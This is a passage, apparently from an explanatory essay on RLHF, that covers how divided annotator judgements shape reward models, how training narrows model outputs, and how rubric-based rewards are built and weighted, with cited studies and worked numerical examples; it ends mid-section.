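Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of machine-written summaries of news articles. The experts rated coherence (how well organised a summary is), consistency (whether its facts match the source), fluency (the quality of its sentences) and relevance (whether it selects the important content). In the table, 1 means the model and the experts ranked the summaries in the same order, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

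| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 (overlap of single words) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

This may support the distinction between wrong summaries and merely different ones. The models learned most about factual consistency, where a summary can be wrong for every reader, from the high-agreement pairs. They learned most about relevance from the balanced set, which included contested pairs, and relevance is where readers' needs differ. Gooding and Mansoor similarly conclude that the models learned distinct aspects of quality.

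But the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Gooding and Mansoor say that their random sample had much the same distribution of agreement as the balanced set, so the models trained on the two should have performed similarly. Yet their correlations for consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. If similar training sets can produce a gap that large, the similar gap between the models trained on the high-agreement and balanced sets may have little to do with agreement. Averaged across the four qualities, the model trained on the random sample did best.

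The only consistent result across the experiment is that the lowest-agreement set did poorly. When Gooding and Mansoor trained small summarisers with the four reward models, that set again gave the worst results and the balanced set the best. However, they scored the summaries by word overlap with the Reddit users' own summaries, which is a poor test of quality.

All four sets were the same size, so the experiment shows what happens when contested pairs replace clearer ones. A developer who already has the data must instead decide whether to train on all of it or filter some out. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their comparisons generally made the reward model less accurate.

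Removing contested pairs can do harm. Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare a long answer with a short one. On 200 of the pairs everyone would choose the long answer, and on the other 800 people are evenly split, so about 600 votes go to the long answer. A reward model whose only input is length will learn to score the long answer 0.405 higher. If the developer removes the 800 contested pairs, every remaining vote goes to the long answer, and the difference in scores grows as far as training allows. The contested pairs had correctly limited the reward for length, because people don't generally agree that longer answers are better.

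Careless votes do less damage than one might expect. If 90% of annotators would reject an invented fact, but a fifth of all votes are random clicks, the recorded share falls to 82% and the fitted gap falls from 2.2 to 1.5, but the order of the two answers stays the same. Careless votes are still worth removing if the developer can identify them by a sign such as an annotator spending two seconds on a long answer. Filtering out votes because they disagree with other people's is a bad method, because it also removes careful dissenters.

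The case for leaving out divided pairs is stronger when the purpose is to test a model. A benchmark that always picks one winner will penalize models for reasonable choices. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts they predicted to be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's automatic judge preferred compliance every time. They recommend that general benchmarks keep only the examples on which people largely agree.

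### Why learning works at all

Reward models are still useful, because annotators agree on much of what they want. Annotators preferred the Reddit summaries that models trained with RLHF produced, and as of 2025 some of the highest-scoring open reward models were still trained with only the Bradley–Terry loss.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the scores rank answers by their average value. Each person's opinion of an answer must consist of a shared part and a personal deviation, and the deviations must be independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Deviations then favour each answer as often as they count against it, so they cancel out. If 60% of people prefer one type of answer to another, a single vote has a 40% chance of favouring the less popular type, but the chance that most of 100 independent votes favour it is only about 2%.

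Real disagreements don't fully meet this condition. Someone who likes long answers will tend to like all of them, so their deviations are not independent. In the drug trial, facts about price matter far more to the budget officer than to the reviewer, so the deviations are not the same for every summary. The scores are most trustworthy where the shared part is large compared with these differences.

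Suppose annotators reject a summary with an invented fact 90% of the time when the alternative is accurate, and 55% of them prefer the longer of two accurate summaries. A reward model that learns both patterns perfectly will subtract 2.2 points for an invented fact and add 0.2 for greater length. A longer summary with an invented fact will then score 2.0 points below a shorter accurate one, as nearly every reader would want. Between two accurate summaries, the longer one will score 0.2 points higher, although 45% of readers would prefer the shorter one.

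## How do divided judgements change what the trained model writes?

The reward model's scores rank P, O and R, but the policy has to write one of them whenever a user asks for a summary. Training therefore uses the gaps between scores to set how often the policy writes each answer, and even a small gap can make it write the higher-scoring one almost every time.

### From a 2–1 vote to near-certainty

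An answer's full reward is its score minus the KL penalty, β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. The penalty on an answer grows as the policy writes that answer more often. As long as one answer has a higher full reward than another, the policy can raise its average reward by writing the first more often and the second less. It has nothing left to gain once every answer has the same full reward, which happens when

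π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The best fit to the three readers' 2–1 votes gave P, O and R scores of 0.47, 0 and −0.47. Suppose the starting model writes each summary a third of the time. The table shows how often the best policy writes each one at different values of β.

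| β | P | O | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 31.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 64.8% | 25.3% | 9.9% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 0.01% | almost 0% |

At β = 1, the policy writes P and O in the same proportion as people would prefer them under the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 0.05, the value used in the Reddit project, it writes P more than 10,000 times as often as O, even though one of the three readers preferred O.

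The penalty does little to prevent this because it is so small. A policy that always writes P has an average score of 0.47 instead of 0. It writes P three times as often as the starting model did, and the penalty for that is only 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055 points.

Only the ratio of r to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Majority labels can therefore narrow the policy further by widening the gaps between scores. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split, a majority label raised the gap from 0.405 to about 2.1, which has the same effect as dividing β by about five.

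### What real training does differently

Real policies don't reach this optimum. They use the same parameters for every prompt, so they can't set each answer's probability independently. There are also a vast number of possible summaries, and their starting probabilities are very unequal. If the starting model wrote R 100 times as often as P, the best policy at β = 1 would still write R 39 times as often as P. At β = 0.05, it would write P more than a million times as often as R.

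Developers also try to keep the model's answers from converging. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual methods: a strong KL penalty, a mixture of rewards, early stopping, and settings that make the finished model choose its words more randomly. It argues that answers still converge even with careful tuning, because maximising the average reward itself favours a single outcome.

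The policy can also keep varying its wording after it has converged on one selection of facts, since a reward model tends to give paraphrases similar scores. The formula therefore gives the direction in which training changes a model, but the size of the change in a real model has to be measured.

### Preference collapse

A large β reduces the scores' influence but keeps more of the starting model's habits. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that standard RLHF therefore misrepresents people's preferences even when the reward model captures them perfectly. Their standard is "preference matching", which means that if 70% of people prefer A to B, the policy should write A in 70% of the cases where it writes one of the two.

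At β = 1, standard RLHF meets this criterion only if the starting model is equally likely to write either answer. If the starting model writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, the trained policy writes them in the ratio 0.7 × 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.2, so A's share is 90%. If the starting model writes A 1% of the time and B 99%, A's share after training is only about 2%, even though most people prefer A.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the starting model almost always writes the same one of two answers, and the trained policy does too, whatever people prefer. The near-certainty about P arose differently, from a small β and equal starting chances.

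The researchers generated two answers to each prompt with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see whether such extremes occur. The starting model usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect this is partly due to length, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each extra token has a probability of one half, ten more tokens make an answer about a thousand times less probable.

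This measure can exaggerate the loss of content because it compares exact wordings. A writer could word a long summary for the reviewer in thousands of ways. The policy might write each version very rarely and still often include the facts meant for the reviewer.

To correct this, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. The full reward becomes r(x, y) − log π(y|x), and the policy that maximises it writes P 50% of the time, O 31% and R 19%, whatever probabilities the starting model gave them. The new term would also encourage nonsense if it applied to every possible string of tokens. The researchers therefore use it only for answers that the starting model gives at least a certain probability, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

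With the correction, the mismatch between the policy and the reward model, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both models were still far from a match. In one setting, the average answer also grew from 131 tokens to more than 200. The test used the reward model as its standard, so it doesn't show that the answers matched people's real preferences any better.

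Matching the votes isn't always desirable either. If 10% of annotators prefer a summary with an invented fact to an accurate one, a matched policy will write the invented fact one time in ten. It will also choose among sound summaries at random. With shares of 50%, 31% and 19%, the patient would get an average of 8.0 points instead of the 10 she gets from P. The budget officer would gain about 0.9 points and the reviewer about 0.5, so the three together would do slightly worse than if the policy always wrote P. Matching makes more sense when the user needs to know the proportions. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers' preferences split 90–10 or 20–80.

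### How much variety do models lose?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested RLHF on the Reddit summaries with a newer 7-billion-parameter model, the original preference data and the same β of 0.05. For each of 500 inputs, they sampled 16 outputs and measured how much these differed in word sequences and meaning, and how often they contradicted one another. Outputs for a single input varied substantially less after RLHF than after imitation training. Outputs for different inputs also became more alike on some measures, though less so. The RLHF models performed better than the imitation-trained ones, including on news articles, which were not used to train the summarisers. GPT-4, rather than people, judged performance, and the models are now old.

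*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) located the loss of variety more precisely by following Olmo 3, a model family with publicly available data and intermediate versions, through its training. Two lines of the model, Think and Instruct, first imitated example answers, then learned from preference pairs, and finally trained on checkable rewards. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety and averaged over 15 tasks.

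| Line | Imitation | Preference pairs | Checkable rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss of variety in both Think and Instruct came before preference training. Think had first been trained to imitate answers from just two other models, which probably left little variety for preference training to remove. In Instruct, preference training removed a good deal, especially on summarisation and questions about code. Versions that skipped both stages kept 93% of the base model's variety on average.

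RLHF therefore doesn't account for all the uniformity of current models. These figures also don't isolate the effect of human disagreement, because a GPT model judged some of Instruct's preference pairs and the last stage used no KL penalty.

The remaining variety was mostly in the wording. Vocabulary and phrasing stayed about as varied as before or became more varied, while the average difference in meaning between two answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 to about 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no difference. A user who asks for a summary twice may get two differently worded versions with much the same content.

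Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared finished models from many developers. They collected real chat requests that had no single right answer, nearly a quarter of which involved explaining a concept. Each model wrote 50 answers to each of 100 requests. In 79% of these sets, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning and answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

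Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will resemble each other. In the data from *Artificial Hivemind*, even answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models appear to converge, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

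Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the answers compared it to a river. However, answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are less varied than people. The team ran a small pilot to collect some, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

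Models don't always converge on similar answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models produce answers that are too varied on some datasets, and further fine-tuning can correct either too little variety or too much.

### When is less variety an improvement?

A model that stops inventing facts will write less varied summaries, and that loss of variety is nothing to regret. Karouzos and colleagues separated it from a loss of variety among correct answers, using six tasks with checkable answers. They measured variety among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, the correct answers would have stayed as varied as before.

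The result depended on the task. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a particular format. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and less than 10% for another, where nearly all the lost variety had come from incorrect answers.

Summaries have no such automatic check. Summarisation showed the largest loss of variety in meaning, but quality also rose sharply. A language-model judge gave the base model's summaries of news articles win rates of 26% to 48%, and the trained models' summaries 83% to 95%. These rates don't show which kind of variety disappeared, because average quality would rise whether a model kept only P or dropped only its bad summaries. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a more favourable result from *Evaluating the Diversity and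 Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), where models trained on preferences kept more variety among their high-quality answers.

A developer could test whether training has removed only errors or has also removed sound alternatives. Annotators would check summaries from before and after training for errors, then list the facts in each one that passed. Suppose 60 out of 100 summaries pass before training, ten with each of six selections of facts, and 96 out of 100 pass afterwards. If each selection now appears in 16 summaries, training has removed errors and kept the sound alternatives. If 90 of the 96 contain the same selection, it has removed sound alternatives as well. The developer should compare equal numbers of sound summaries, because a larger sample will usually contain more selections by chance.

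Another test is to name the reader in the prompt. If a policy that writes P by default still writes R when a user says the summary is for a scientific reviewer, training has changed the default without removing the alternative. Schaeffer and colleagues found some evidence of this with metaphors. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, though, so the prompts may mainly have spread the answers more evenly over ideas the models already used.

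### What decides between equally good answers?

When two answers are about equally good in content, small differences in length, layout or wording can decide which one the policy writes. The table applies the formula to two answers that start out equally likely, with a β of 0.05.

| Annotators who prefer A | Score gap | Share of A in the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 69% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 83% |
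| 55% | 0.20 | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 99.97% |
| 90% | 2.20 | almost 100% |

A developer wants the result in the last row if A is accurate and B contains an invented fact. But the policy favours the majority's choice almost as strongly when raters split 60–40 over style as when they split 90–10 over an error.

The scores are also least reliable when gaps are small. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs, and compared these with the scores from six highly ranked reward models. The scores followed people's average ratings less closely when answers were of similar quality, and also when annotators disagreed. Some of the drop for similar answers is unavoidable because small differences in ratings are hard to predict, but training acts on the predicted gap even when it is mostly noise.

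Length, the subject of *A Long Way to Go* (2023), is a familiar example. In the Reddit project, longer summaries accounted for only part of the larger RLHF model's success, and the 48-token limit kept the policy from lengthening them much further. Chat answers usually have no such limit, so if each extra paragraph slightly raises the score, training rewards the policy for adding more.

The same can happen with format, which annotators of the chat datasets often disagreed about. If 60% of them prefer a list and 40% prefer prose, the best policy in the table writes more than 3,000 lists for every prose answer.

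Annotators also tend to choose text that sounds familiar, according to the 2025 work that introduced Verbalized Sampling, a method of prompting a model for several answers and their probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes this finding as a preference for answers that are more probable under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More preference data would not remove this bias, because the reward model would only learn it more accurately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also attributes the problem to the data and not just to the training algorithm.

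The bias also compounds, because the starting model writes typical wording most often. Suppose it writes a familiar explanation twice as often as an equally good but less usual one, and 52% of annotators prefer the familiar one. Training at β = 0.05 then makes the model write the familiar one about ten times as often as the other.

Tone may narrow in a similar way. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that summaries become more accurate as RLHF proceeds but lose emotional language, so a phrase such as "deeply concerning" may become a neutral statement of fact. A neutral summary of the wedding-dress post might suit someone who wants only the events, but not a friend who needs to know how much the writer dreads the shopping trip.

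### Shared bias or different tastes?

A 60–40 preference for longer answers, like any such split, can come from a slight bias that most annotators share, perhaps because detail looks like effort, or from differences in taste. To find out which, a developer could give every annotator 100 pairs of equally good answers, one longer than the other. If the bias is shared, everyone would choose the longer answer about 60 times, but if tastes differ, some would choose it almost every time and others almost never.

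A shared bias about length and a difference in taste can produce the same policy but need different corrections. If the shared bias has nothing to do with what readers need, the developer can subtract the effect of length from the score without making any group of readers worse off. If readers' tastes differ, the same correction would leave the policy choosing between long and short answers more or less at random. Many readers would still get a length they don't want, because the policy would have no information about who was asking.

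A preference that nearly everyone shares isn't necessarily a bias, though. Familiar wording may be quicker to understand, which is a good reason to choose it. But as with the Harvard physics lectures, only a test can show whether people also learn more from it.

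## Can instructions or rubrics settle what counts as a good answer?

If annotators disagree because nobody told them what to value, a developer could tell them, but whether that helps depends on what the developer wants to learn. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, researchers encourage annotators to give their own views, in order to survey and model different beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, researchers discourage personal views and ask everyone to apply one stated belief, so that a model trained on the labels will apply it consistently.

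"Which summary of the drug trial would you rather have?" is a descriptive question. The patient picks P, the budget officer picks O, the reviewer picks R, and none of them is wrong. "Which summary tells a hospital more about its costs?" is a prescriptive question, and all three should pick O because it covers hospital stays and price. If the reviewer picks R, she has misread the summaries or the question was unclear.

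Prescriptive answers can be used to identify careless annotators. This is harder to do with descriptive answers, where an unusual choice may be sincere. But prescriptive answers don't measure what readers want. Even if every annotator agreed that O gives a hospital more information about costs, the developer still wouldn't know how many readers care about costs. The questions that led summary writers to choose more similar facts had the same limit, since the researchers had picked the questions. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should explicitly aim for one approach, because data that are partly subjective by accident serve no clear purpose.

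### Six qualities without exchange rates

The instructions for the Reddit project were partly subjective. Stiennon and colleagues wanted them to be prescriptive, and listed six qualities in order, starting with essence, clarity and accuracy. But they gave no fixed rule for trading one quality off against another, and expected annotators to learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

Ranking qualities by importance still leaves many comparisons between summaries unsettled. Suppose one summary is better on essence, another is better on clarity and accuracy, and they are equal on everything else. If the six qualities have weights of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in order of importance, the second summary wins by 9 points to 6. If essence instead has a weight of 10, which still fits the order in the instructions, the first wins by 10 to 9.

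The team also had annotators score some summaries from 1 to 7 on separate qualities, with much firmer rules. A summary with any statement that was not in the post could get no more than 5 for accuracy. One that left out an important piece of information would get about 4 for coverage. Under these rules, the broader of the two wedding-dress summaries would lose points for accuracy because of its invented detail, and the accurate one would lose points for coverage. Annotators who disagreed about which summary was better could still agree on these deductions. But they also had to score overall quality, where they could consider all these qualities and any others, and the instructions left them to decide which of the two flaws was worse.

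For news articles, the team told annotators to put less emphasis on flowing sentences, because journalists had written the reference summaries as bullet points. It also told them to put less emphasis on matching the purpose of the original text, which mattered more for a Reddit post asking for advice. Both changes are sensible, but because of them "good summary" meant something slightly different in each task.

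### The screen is part of the question

In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators at Google judged summaries of web articles on two screens. On the old screen, they picked the best of five summaries. On the new one, they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked, and could select a word to highlight it everywhere it appeared in the article and the summaries. On each screen, three annotators judged the summaries of each of 500 articles.

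The average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46 with the new screen, which the researchers had designed with the annotators' advice and expected to help. Assuming annotators picked each of the five summaries equally often, this means their agreement on the best one fell from about 67% to 57%.

The result doesn't show that highlighting reduces agreement, because the annotators were also doing a harder task and had used the old screen for at least six months. Over the last 100 judgements on the new screen, kappa recovered to 0.52. All six annotators said highlighting was useful, though one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a tool because they want to keep their jobs.

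The new screen also recorded how often annotators changed their minds about the best summary, and this was related to how much they agreed with one another. A developer who collects only one vote per pair could use this kind of record to find pairs where the annotator had no settled preference.

### How OpenAI's contractors rate answers

Developers still rely on people's ratings. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media investigation, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users. According to an account of the investigation by the French technology site Clubic, contractors read a user's prompt, write a sentence about what the user wanted, and compare four replies. They then note at least three ways the replies match or miss the behaviour OpenAI expects, and score each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

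Much of the guidance for contractors is prescriptive. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...". Two contractors who know that rule should agree on whether a reply breaks it. They may agree less about what the user wanted, because they have to infer it from the conversation. And unless the guidelines assign a weight to each point, a contractor who finds that a reply meets two points and misses one has to decide whether it deserves a 4 or a 6.

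One contractor complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* lists some of the targets, including fewer emojis, less flattery and more restrained language. If OpenAI tightened its rule on emojis halfway through the project, two identical replies could get different scores from contractors who both followed the rules. A reward model trained on both scores could not distinguish this from disagreement between the contractors unless its input included the guideline version. The contractors also flag only obvious factual mistakes, so a score of 7 is weak evidence that a reply is correct.

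### How does a rubric become a reward?

A rubric breaks the judgement of an answer into separate criteria, which a language model can apply to far more answers than people could read. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers use rubrics where no program can check an answer, and also alongside rewards from automatic checks. In mathematics, for instance, a rubric can penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

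Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models for medicine and science in this way at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Their method has five steps:

1. A strong language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't.
2. It labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An answer earns the weight of a Pitfall by avoiding the error.
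3. The policy writes 16 answers to the prompt.
4. A second language model, the judge, checks every answer against every criterion.
5. Training makes answers that score above the average of the 16 more probable, and those below it less probable.

The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is the weight of the criteria it meets, as a share of the total weight:

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If the only criterion is that the final answer is correct, the formula reduces to an ordinary checkable reward.

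### Two rankings from one set of facts

Suppose someone asks why their circuit breaker trips whenever they run the kettle and the heater together. Both of these answers are correct:

Answer A: "Together they draw more current than the circuit can safely carry, so the breaker cuts the power. Plug one of them into a socket on another circuit."

Answer B: "The more current a wire carries, the hotter it gets. The kettle and heater together draw more than the circuit's wires can safely carry, so the breaker cuts the power before the wires overheat."

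The table shows their scores using the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*, first for a householder who wants the power back on and then for a student who wants to understand what happened.

| Criterion | A | B | Weight for householder | Weight for student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the two appliances together draw too much current | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Says how to stop the tripping | Yes | No | 1.0 | 0.3 |
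| Explains why too much current is dangerous | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Avoids dangerous advice | Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Reward for A** | | | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| **Reward for B** | | | 0.69 | 0.90 |

A wins for the householder and B for the student, although every "yes" and "no" stays the same. Two people could settle a disagreement about one of those entries by rereading the answer, but not a disagreement about the weights, which depend on who is asking and why.

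Weights also determine how much an error lowers an answer's score. Suppose answer C gives the right cause and recommends fitting a larger breaker, which would stop the tripping but could let the wires overheat. With the householder's weights, C scores 2.0 out of 3.2, or 0.63. Answer D, which gives the right cause and nothing else, scores 1.9 out of 3.2, or 0.59. The dangerous answer scores higher than the harmless one because the credit for offering a remedy is larger than the penalty for a bad one. A developer can prevent this by giving no reward to an answer with a serious error and using weights only to rank the rest. This fits the idea of an acceptable set better than a plain sum does, though someone still has to decide which errors are serious.

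### How well do rubric rewards work?

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote detailed rubrics. In one experiment they trained on about 3,500 of the prompts, tested on 1,000 others, and varied only the source of the training signal.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
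| One overall score from a judge | 23.9% |
| One overall score from a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly beat a single overall score on HealthBench, but they have an advantage there because HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics. On a multiple-choice science test without that advantage, the best relative gain over a single score was 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench in the main experiment.

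The physicians' rubrics and the model's led to similar average scores. This is useful to a developer who can't afford physicians, but it doesn't mean that the model chose the criteria a physician would have, or that two physicians would have chosen the same ones.

Reference answers helped, probably because a good medical answer has to include certain facts. For summaries, they could bring back the old problem of judging every summary against a single reference. If a model writes criteria from summary P alone, the criteria will be mentions of hospital stays and side effects. Summary O then meets one of the two and R meets neither, although R is the best summary for the reviewer. Drawing criteria from several good summaries, as the pyramid method does, would reduce the problem.

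Gunjal and colleagues also compared judges with and without rubrics on about 3,000 pairs of answers to HealthBench prompts. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, especially the smaller ones. But in each pair, a practitioner had approved one answer and the other was an altered version. So the test measures how well judges notice that an answer has been made worse, which is easier to define than which of two sound answers is better.

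### Who does the weighing?

In the most successful version of the method, the researchers gave the judge the whole rubric, with its labels, and asked for one score from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula. They found that fixed weights offered more control but could be brittle. Letting the judge weigh the criteria may well produce better answers, but then nobody can see how much a missing remedy counts compared with a missing reason.

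A judge that sees many criteria at once may also apply each one differently than it would alone. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this with OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one case, a reply called melatonin generally safe for a 10-year-old, suggested trying it for a few weeks and didn't mention seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, judged that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the full set.

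The inconsistency was almost always in this lenient direction, and it grew with the number of rules for every model tested. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. These were rules of conduct rather than criteria for good explanations, so the size of the effect may differ for explanations. Still, even a criterion with a factual answer needs a judge that applies it the same way each time. Checking criteria one at a time avoids the problem but takes more calls to the judge.

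### Choosing the criteria

Bad criteria can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-4o picked the better of two answers when given different kinds of rubric. They used two tests. The first, JudgeBench, had 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and the second had about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

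| Rubric | JudgeBench | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Refined, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

If more than two of eight sample answers met a criterion, a model refined the rubric by splitting that criterion into narrower ones, then removed duplicates. The method in the last row also reduces the weight of criteria that answers tend to meet or fail together. Otherwise, a rubric with the criteria "clear", "easy to follow" and "well explained" might count one quality three times.

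Changing the weights moved accuracy by about three points, far less than changing the criteria did. Weights may still matter more than this suggests, because neither test measures whether the same weights suit a householder and a student. On JudgeBench, one answer is usually better for everyone. The other test has a recorded winner for each pair, so a rubric can score well by fitting the most common preferences.

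The refinement also discarded any criterion that favoured answers from a weaker model over those from a stronger one. This is a reasonable way to catch criteria that reward errors. But if the stronger model tends to write longer answers, this step could also remove a criterion that asks for brevity, even though some readers would want to keep it.

Agreement between rubrics is another possible guide. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to write criteria as well as answers. The policy wrote four sets of criteria for each prompt, and part of its reward depended on how closely a set's scores matched the average of the other sets' scores. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 56.3 across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, compared with 53.2 for the best comparable method. A model from a different developer graded the tests, which makes it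 less likely that the policy had merely learned the preferences of the judge used in training.

However, rewarding this kind of agreement works against criteria written for an unusual reader. If the patient, the budget officer and the reviewer each wrote a rubric with their own weights for the drug trial, the reviewer's would rank the summaries R, P, O, and the average of the other two would rank them O, P, R. Because these rankings are exact opposites, the reviewer's rubric would get no credit for agreement. Four sets of criteria from one model may also agree only because the same model wrote them.

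### Criteria and weights that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less informative as the model being trained improves. Once all the answers to a prompt meet a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score, which cancels out when training compares each answer with the average. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced such criteria with new ones based on the remaining differences between the answers, and kept the rest of the rubric. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and tested it on 596 requests, using twelve fixed measures of quality and scores out of 100.

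| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Fixed rubric shared by each type of video | 72.8 |
| New criteria that reward a desired quality | 74.0 |
| New criteria that penalise an observed flaw | 75.8 |

Penalising flaws worked best. Tian and colleagues point out that a criterion about a flaw leaves the writer free to choose how to fix it. Countless endings would satisfy "The ending does not contradict the opening scene", but "the hero forgives her brother" allows only one kind. Criteria about flaws therefore suit tasks with many good answers, because they can exclude bad answers without choosing among the good ones. The advantage over rewarding desired qualities was less than two points, though, and both versions still left room for different scripts. GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and also marked the test, so the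 scores partly reflect one model's standard for a good script, but in blind comparisons people also preferred the version that penalised flaws.

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the weights change instead. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a judge compares every pair under every criterion. With five criteria, that takes 140 comparisons. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the eight answers well and doesn't duplicate the others. The method then mixes these weights with ones a model set in advance. It rewards answers for being close to the best results under each criterion and far from the worst.

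An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 with only the preset weights. Comparing answers in pairs mattered more than the weights, since the average fell to 57.9 when the judge scored each answer separately. One model judged the answers in both training and testing, which may have raised the scores, though the competing methods used that judge too.

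Weights from the data measure how well a criterion separates the current answers, which can differ from how much it matters to a reader. Suppose one of the eight answers contains a dangerous error, four use a list, and the only two criteria check for these features. By the method's formula, the list criterion gets 60% of the data-derived weight and the error criterion gets 40%, because a four-four split separates the answers better than a seven-one split. Shen, Liu and colleagues recognise that these weights don't measure importance, which is why they mix in the preset ones. A person or a model still has to set how much a dangerous error counts.

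### Would two rubric writers agree?

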